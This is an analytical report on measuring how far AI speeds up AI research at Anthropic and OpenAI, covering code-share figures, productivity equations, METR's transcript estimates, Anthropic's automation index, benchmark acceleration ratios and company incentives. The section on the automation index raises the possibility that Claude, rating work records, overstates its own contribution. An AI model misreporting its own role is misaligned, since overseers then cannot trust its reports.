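AI companies can also count the code their staff merge, the sessions they run with AI agents, and the experiments they start. With such records, nobody has to remember how much work got done. But someone still has to estimate how much would have got done without AI, which staff find hardest to judge. Most records also count activity, and a company can become much busier without its models improving any faster.

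### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

Anthropic does the counting itself, using software that classifies each merged line as written by Claude or not. Its leaders have given a higher figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier version of the 90% claim and estimated that the share of merged code was then more like 50%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once, the share was probably closer to 90%. The choice of code to count could therefore nearly double the result.

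Even an exact share is weak evidence about productivity. If Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers are ten times as productive only if they write the other 10% as fast as they wrote code before, all of Claude's code was worth writing, and coding is their whole job. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would correspond to a gain of less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that this would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way, even though good engineers take responsibility for what they merge. Both can be right, because code can pass every review and still contribute little to the research.

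In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in the baseline period. The baseline is 2024 in one part of the document and 2021–2025 in another, which makes some difference because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Anthropic calls the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", though it says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

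Together, the two figures reveal a problem with the count. If Claude writes 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged before. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more of it by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that its software misses some of Claude's lines and that the remaining 20% includes code generated automatically by other tools. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80%, but some of the growth in volume may come from this automatically generated code.

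Anthropic considers the 8x figure consistent with the 4x that staff reported for Mythos Preview. It adds that the poll asked staff about output on projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the extra work that inflates such answers. But the two figures aren't independent, because an engineer who sees Claude produce far more code than she ever did will probably feel more productive, whether or not the code is useful.

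### From lines of code to productivity

Kwa tries to work out how much more research an Anthropic researcher gets done if she produces eight times as much code. He starts with this equation:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with her other work. Only the code term changes, so research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

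This equation assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work to a certain fixed degree. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general one, in which a parameter σ sets how easily one can replace the other. At low values, more code is of little use without more thinking and analysis to go with it. He assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, which gives two equations:

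U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is the gain in research output, g is how much faster coding goes, and M is the growth in code, here 8. Once σ is chosen, the two equations determine g and U. For example, if σ is 2, they become U = (g + 1)/2 and g² = 8U, so g is about 4.8 and U is about 2.9.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
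|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simple equation) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The gain in the last column hardly changes with σ. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The gain is this stable partly by luck, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output grows by about e², or 7.4 times.

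The estimate is much less stable if β, the coding share, changes. With a share of 30%, the simple equation gives 1.9x, and with 70% it gives 4.3x. Any share below a third puts the gain under 2x. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it. So although the calculation begins with a count of merged lines, it still depends on people's impressions of how researchers used to spend their time. Anthropic could replace those impressions with data from old calendars and code records.

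### What the extra code is worth

All of these results assume that a line of code written in 2026 is equal to one written in 2024. Kwa relaxes this assumption by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and supposing that AI speeds up high-stakes work much less. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on each, they would now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an overall gain of about 2.5x. Other plausible splits give gains between 2.3x and 2.7x.

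AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did tasks with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. If that applied at Anthropic, the 8x would shrink to about 4.4x, and the gain in research output to between 1.8x and 2.1x. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the baseline. It has more than tripled since then, but the newer models don't seem much wordier.

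Kwa's examples of code that METR's staff would never have written by hand include code to diagram all the dependencies in a project, and code to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. His colleague Nate Rush thinks such code could undermine the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has produced only around 2.5 times as much real code, and the simple equation gives a gain of about 1.6x.

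The disagreement is partly about whether researchers use their time well. Kwa reasons that people wouldn't write eight times as much code if it hardly helped, so the other parts of research can't be a strict bottleneck. One could equally assume the bottleneck exists and conclude that researchers are writing too much code. Kwa concedes that they may be doing so because coding has become more fun. Much of Anthropic's code also goes into products, which may be worth a lot to the company without speeding up its research.

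Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5x. Under both steps of Greenblatt's equation, that would make overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast, and Rush's figures would make it about 1.2 times as fast, both short of a doubling. Kwa thinks a doubling would take a gain of about 3.5x, because he applies only the first step, which covers algorithms.

Anthropic could settle part of this by taking samples of old and new code and having a model remove every line the program doesn't need to keep working. Comparing how much is left of each would show how wordy the new code is relative to the old, but not whether anybody needed the program.

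### Time savings in METR's transcripts

A transcript of a session with a coding agent records what someone asked for and what the agent did, which allows a more direct estimate of the time saved. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

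METR used the transcripts to calculate the time a person spent, counting each ten-minute window in which she typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if she had several sessions open. This misses some of her work, since half an hour of reading the agent's code without typing a message adds nothing to the total.

Another AI model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o first condensed each transcript but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. METR told GPT-5 not to count failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, or trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed.

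The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. METR checked the model's estimates against 34 made by its staff, 26 of which were staff members' estimates for their own sessions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, which is close enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none but not 4x from 8x.

The model's estimates were usually too high. It tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid the work. METR's staff also specialise, so they would have needed less time than a generic engineer. When METR asked several of them to estimate their own time savings at the end of the day, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. The transcript method may therefore have been more optimistic than developers' own opinions, which had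 been too optimistic in the 2025 trial.

The range also applies only to work that people chose to do with Claude Code, some of which they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member said they would otherwise have skipped 3.5 of eight code changes, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

Estimates of speedup can change a lot when they allow for unassisted work and for work that would have been skipped without AI. Suppose an engineer works 10x faster with Claude Code and uses it for half of a 40-hour week. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 20 × 10 + 20 = 220 hours, a gain of 5.5x. If 47% of the assisted work was worthless, only 126 hours' worth remains, a gain of about 3.2x. The true gain would probably lie between the two, since work that someone would have skipped can still have some value. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that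 greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but probably nobody would have spent that long on them.

METR therefore treats each person's figure as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other AI tools, which could have helped even more, though METR doubts they did for these seven people.

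The person with the highest time savings ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's 2025 trial had developers do one task at a time, so it would have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But the tasks people add because they have a spare agent may also be the least important.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates how much of each kind of research work Claude does, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the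 task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and building, testing and deploying the solution without a person.

Anthropic built the index by having Claude models rate Slack messages and other work records. These records contain opinion, because a message about who did the work is an employee's account of it. Claude may also rate its own contribution too generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

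If Claude always overrated itself by the same amount, the increase since February would still be real, although the index would be too high throughout. But the bias could grow if Claude now writes more of the records that the index draws on and describes its own part in them.

Some evidence suggests that a Claude judge doesn't simply favour Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, in which the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But choosing the better of two next steps is different from judging who led a project. For the index, Anthropic could ask staff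 to rate a sample of the same work and compare the answers, as METR did with its 34 time estimates.

The jump to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved all of it to AL4. The percentage also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads one of 100 equally weighted tasks, and the company then adds 34 minor tasks with the same weight that Claude also leads. Its share rises to 35 out of 134, or 26%, even though people do as much of the original work as before. An index with a fixed list of tasks and fixed weights would avoid this second problem.

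The index also doesn't convert directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the work it leads.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the published evidence shows how much staff use the system rather than what it can do.

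By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the company consumes, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours that lead to an improvement.

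Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than hours of agent time, but OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even if their tools hadn't improved. Dividing the number of experiments by the available computing power would remove some of this effect, though experiments also vary in size.

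The best evidence for the claim comes from tasks that researchers gave to agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But even among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people had to intervene at least once in more than half.

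This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but it shows how much the definition allows. The tasks in this figure are also shorter than the multi-day tasks in the claim, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. A one-line correction and a two-hour rescue each count as one intervention, so the count can't show how much human time the agents saved. Recording how long people spent on each intervention would be more useful.

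OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Research code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. If planning limits research, growth in the other categories will add less and less to the overall pace. OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

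OpenAI's record of requests for technical help may be more informative than lines of code. Researchers post fewer requests in a main internal support channel than they used to, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. One team has stopped holding office hours and works on other improvements instead. Unlike lines of code, this measure can't rise just because AI makes something easier to produce. It tracks work that people no longer do, although researchers may sometimes be accepting a worse answer from an agent.

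### From activity to results

Two studies from outside the AI companies suggest that a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in results. One, by He and colleagues (July 2026), found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. That is far below Anthropic's 8x, but a pull request can contain any number of lines, so the same work can give very different figures depending on whether pull requests or lines are counted. Pull requests also measure activity rather than results, because the project may reject a proposed change or never need it.

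Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of that difference may not be a loss, because a project that releases a new version every month can put much more into each one without releasing more often. Software releases are also a poor guide to AI research, where running experiments on scarce chips may slow progress more than coding does. Still, if releases respond to coding activity in the same proportion at Anthropic, its 8x increase in code would correspond to about a 1.7x increase in finished work, well below Kwa's 2.5x.

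In AI research, the nearest equivalent to a release is an improvement that a company uses in training its main models. Developers could count these improvements and record how much each one increased training efficiency. The count would leave out dashboards, abandoned experiments and code that nobody needed, but the company would still have to estimate which improvements its researchers would have found without AI.

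## Benchmark trends as a measure of acceleration

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI capabilities improve, and benchmark scores come closer to measuring that than surveys or records of work do. In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate depends on which models METR counts and where the earlier period ends, and it doesn't show how much of the speedup is due to AI.

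### How an index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can track the pace of progress for long, because scores flatten out as models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

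score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%. Models at 150, 160 and 170 score 73%, 88% and 95%. Each step adds ten points of capability, but the score rises by 23, then 15, then 7 percentage points. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress was slowing. The index corrects for this flattening, and harder benchmarks distinguish the models once the easier ones no longer can.

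Anthropic's version, the AECI, rates Claude models on the company's own benchmarks as well as public ones. Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and more long autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index at the top end. He considers Anthropic's version more relevant to a feedback loop in AI research, but outsiders can't recalculate it.

The points have no natural unit. Epoch gave the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, and Todd has heard that Anthropic mistakenly gave that score to a later version of the model, which would make Anthropic's scores too high. The mistake would affect comparisons with other companies' models but not estimates of acceleration, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the ratio between the old and new growth rates.

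### From two slopes to one ratio

To measure acceleration, an analyst plots each new high score on a benchmark against the date of the model that set it. She fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose 15 points a year before the date and 28.5 points a year after it, the ratio is 28.5 / 15 = 1.9, so one year at the new rate brings as much progress as 1.9 years at the old rate.

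By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, each 2.7-fold increase in effective scale corresponds to 6.5 ECI points. If AECI points are equivalent, a slope of 15 points a year means effective scale grows about 10-fold a year (2.7^(15/6.5)), and 28.5 points a year means about 78-fold. In Anthropic's worked example, growth is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at a doubled pace, so a ratio near 2 between the slopes is close to what the company means by doubling. This holds only if a point represents as much growth at the top of the scale as lower down.

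Anthropic applied the method to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and got very different results depending on where it placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so an error of one point in the newer model's score would change the slope after that break by about six points a year, compared with about one if the models were a year apart.

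Anthropic did not believe AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the main advances and called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", though it kept the details of that research private. It also argued that any acceleration from AI must have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview didn't exist while researchers were developing it.

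Greenblatt replied that this makes the newer model more worrying. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more, and the effect would appear only in its successors' scores. A model's place on the trend line is therefore weak evidence of how much it will accelerate research.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that progress had returned to its old pace, because Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers could make much use of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't count towards the line through the best models.

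Estimates were steadier in later system cards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5x or more in Opus 5.5's card and at about 1.7x in Haiku 5.5's.

### METR's estimates

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) from AECI scores up to October 2026. This is higher than the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains.

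METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence beyond the AECI, most of which Anthropic redacted from the public report. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Most of the METR staff on the project agree with the conclusion, but some do not. METR had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power. Doubling the overall pace would therefore take a remarkable increase in the other inputs.

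METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86x |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.3x |
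| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

Both 1.1x and 1.4x lie outside the confidence interval around METR's main estimate. This can happen because the interval reflects how far the scores scatter around the fitted lines, not the analyst's choice of models and dates. The acceleration is therefore more uncertain than the interval suggests.

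Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.9x and 1.4x. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would make its recent growth look like a bigger change than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the other developers' scores are a worse guide to real capability, and there is less reason to prefer the lower estimate.

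Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

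### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's training compute was growing both before and after October 2025, so it contributed to both slopes. It could explain the steeper one only if compute had started to grow faster. In Anthropic's worked example, compute alone would double the pace only if it grew 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. METR saw figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

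This finding weakens one of Todd's explanations for Mythos Preview's high score. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, so he suspected that it came from an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. He may have been right about that model, but one large run doesn't explain a year of faster progress.

With compute ruled out, the other possible causes of the acceleration include new training methods, extra staff and AI itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It had data on headcount, which staff had contributed to which advances, and how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. It also had Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup from AI, along with interviews and surveys. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting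 AI with most of the acceleration, so the public can't see how METR got from this evidence to 80%.

METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% describes October 2026, while the 1.9x covers the whole year before it, so multiplying the two would give a misleading figure for AI's contribution over the year.

If Anthropic's current pace is twice its old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), rather than 2. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the factor is about 1.3 (2 / 1.5).

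These calculations could understate AI's contribution, because research may have become harder. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. If so, Anthropic might now progress more slowly without AI than it did before the acceleration.

For this reason, Cotra estimates that the labour gain needed to double the pace rises from 4–9x at the start of the acceleration to perhaps 10x after several months. That is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. Greenblatt's equation, which leaves out this growing difficulty, implied instead that the staff had overestimated their gains by more than a factor of two. But Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, so its agreement with the staff's figure could easily be a coincidence.

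### Other explanations for the steeper trend

In a November 2026 reply to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have gone through a speedup that OpenAI went through a year earlier. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, but not in 2024. Large-scale training in reasoning may be enough to explain both speedups.

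METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. The length of the acceleration doesn't rule it out either, since OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate after 2024. The argument also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration, but METR based that view on data nostalgebraist can't see.

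OpenAI's future scores could help decide between the two explanations. Its researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if such agents have doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. If it doesn't, the late arrival of reasoning training becomes a more likely explanation, unless Anthropic's agents are much more useful for research than OpenAI's.

A single large jump can also look like faster growth. If scores kept rising by 15 points a year but one model added an extra six, they would rise by 21 points that year, or 1.4 times as fast. Later scores can help distinguish the two, because they should stay parallel to the old trend after a jump but keep moving further above it after a lasting acceleration.

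In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models. Dprkay concludes that METR's data count against a jump without faster growth afterward, but that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, though smaller than 1.9x.

The argument that the trend shows more than a single jump depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent non-public models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal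 models make this argument untenable.

These models may not all provide independent evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and dprkay believes each is a version of the same underlying model as the public one with its date. The unreleased versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

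An analyst who charts released and unreleased models together also has to date them consistently. If a company releases each model three months after training ends, and the analyst dates the older models by release but the newest by the end of training, the last year of progress will seem to have taken nine months. Progress will then appear 1.33 times as fast, even if the pace has not changed.

### Choosing the date and the shape of the trend

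An analyst who looks at the scores before choosing where to put the break will tend to overstate the acceleration, because they will be tempted to pick the date that makes the change look largest. They can use a statistical rule to choose instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several shapes of trend, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, a line with at most one break, and curves that steepen gradually. For the line with at most one break, it uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises each extra quantity estimated. This rule selects the straight line unless a break improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

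A company that sped up once and then kept a steady pace, as it might after adopting a better training method, would show a trend line with one break, while a feedback loop would produce a curve that keeps steepening. The ratio of two average slopes can be 1.9x in both cases, so the ratio alone can't detect the runaway self-improvement that Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch.

METR saw signs that some growth rates have recently increased further. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

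### Benchmarks and real research

Companies can train models on tasks like those in benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises the models' usefulness. This makes the slope too steep only if companies do it more over time, since doing it to a constant extent raises every score without changing the slope. For example, if three of last year's 28.5 points came from additional training of this kind, the real growth was 25.5 points and the acceleration was 1.7x. nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 change in the ordinary ECI too, so training for Anthropic's private benchmarks can't be the whole explanation.

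Even without deliberate tuning, most benchmarks favour well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check, unlike much real work (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR lists the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as one reason why it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also notes that AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which could mean an underestimate.

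For the newest models, METR's time horizon is too imprecise to provide much of a check on developers' own assessments. In early 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that measurement is getting harder as these capabilities improve.

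Ramez Naam has repeatedly questioned claims of an imminent takeoff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's time horizons predict.

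The widening of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance matters more here than its size. If models were always half as capable in real research as on benchmarks, a doubling in the pace of benchmark progress would still mean a doubling in real research. If real-world ability is growing more slowly, benchmark trends overstate the acceleration. However, Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less of this kind, and METR's 1.9x applies only to Anthropic. Progress in real research may have sped up there but not at OpenAI.

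Success rates on real work can also understate progress, because researchers give better models messier assignments. An agent that once received a tidy four-hour task may now receive a four-hour task with vague instructions and a broken codebase, and fail just as often even though it has improved. A company could avoid this problem by giving each new model the same set of past research assignments, including the messy ones. Staff would have to grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

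## Company verdicts, their incentives and what outside reviewers found

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its pace of progress had not doubled. Less than three months later, and nine days before its shares began trading, it declared that it had met its acceleration threshold. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That much money is a reason to look closely at how the company reached each verdict, but it is not evidence that anyone distorted either.

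### What a company gains from each answer

A company that crosses its threshold takes on extra work and may have to slow down. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

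No company wants to pause alone. Semafor reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy commits it to a delay only if the company itself judges that it has a clear lead.

Reporting a high productivity multiplier mostly benefits a developer. Anthropic sells the coding tools that its own staff use, so any claim about how much the tools help also advertises them. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) describes the company's own use of Claude, including its claim that Claude writes 90% of its code, as a shop window. Such claims may also attract researchers and investors. Anthropic needed investors to expect a lot of growth, as it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 against reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according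 to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

A company can therefore benefit from both a large multiplier and a verdict of "not crossed". It can publish both without contradicting itself, as Anthropic did in April when it reported a 4x gain for Mythos Preview and estimated that a doubling would require about 40x. The gain required for a doubling is not well known, so a company has a lot of room to choose a convenient figure.

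Anthropic also has reasons to want the opposite verdict. Amodei is campaigning for a law that would include a "speed limit" to prevent fully automated self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His case is stronger if Anthropic's own research is speeding up dangerously, and a law that binds every company would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone. Some investors may also like to hear that the models are improving twice as fast. A critic can find a motive for whichever answer the company gives, so motives alone are weak evidence of whether the answer is correct.

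Amodei makes the final decision at Anthropic together with Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to ETV Bharat. Both are co-founders and presumably own large stakes. Ordinary employees with shares have less reason to slant their answers, since one reply in a Slack poll won't affect the share price. Owning shares could still make them more willing to believe that Claude is transforming their work and that the company has the risks under control.

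### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15. According to Zinner, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" based on leading indicators, which are signs that appear before finished models' scores do. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reports.

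Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it believed that its models had become "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going. Its threshold requires only that AI *plausibly* account for a substantial part of a doubling, and by calling its models a key factor, Anthropic more or less conceded that AI plays such a role. The August verdict therefore depended heavily on whether one number was above or below 2.

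Anthropic had also revised the threshold on July 8, a week before it measured itself. The new exclusion of steady or slowing progress is very unlikely to have decided the August verdict, because progress was getting faster. Still, changing a threshold so close to the assessment makes the verdict harder to trust. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing its verdict under both wordings.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable. More generally, he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally, because he expects any leading company to rewrite or get round a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects a company to act on an obvious danger even if its model stays technically below the threshold. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think crossing "should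 not count", since that is the point of committing in advance.

The August report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of whether models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

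Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without giving it many general skills, and that the AECI therefore underrates it. If he is right, the index could miss some of the acceleration in the work that speeds up later models. The substitution scores also call for some caution, because the older Mythos Preview did better than Mythos 5. Either way, keeping Model 2 in-house protects the public from misuse but does nothing to slow AI research, because Anthropic's own researchers use it.

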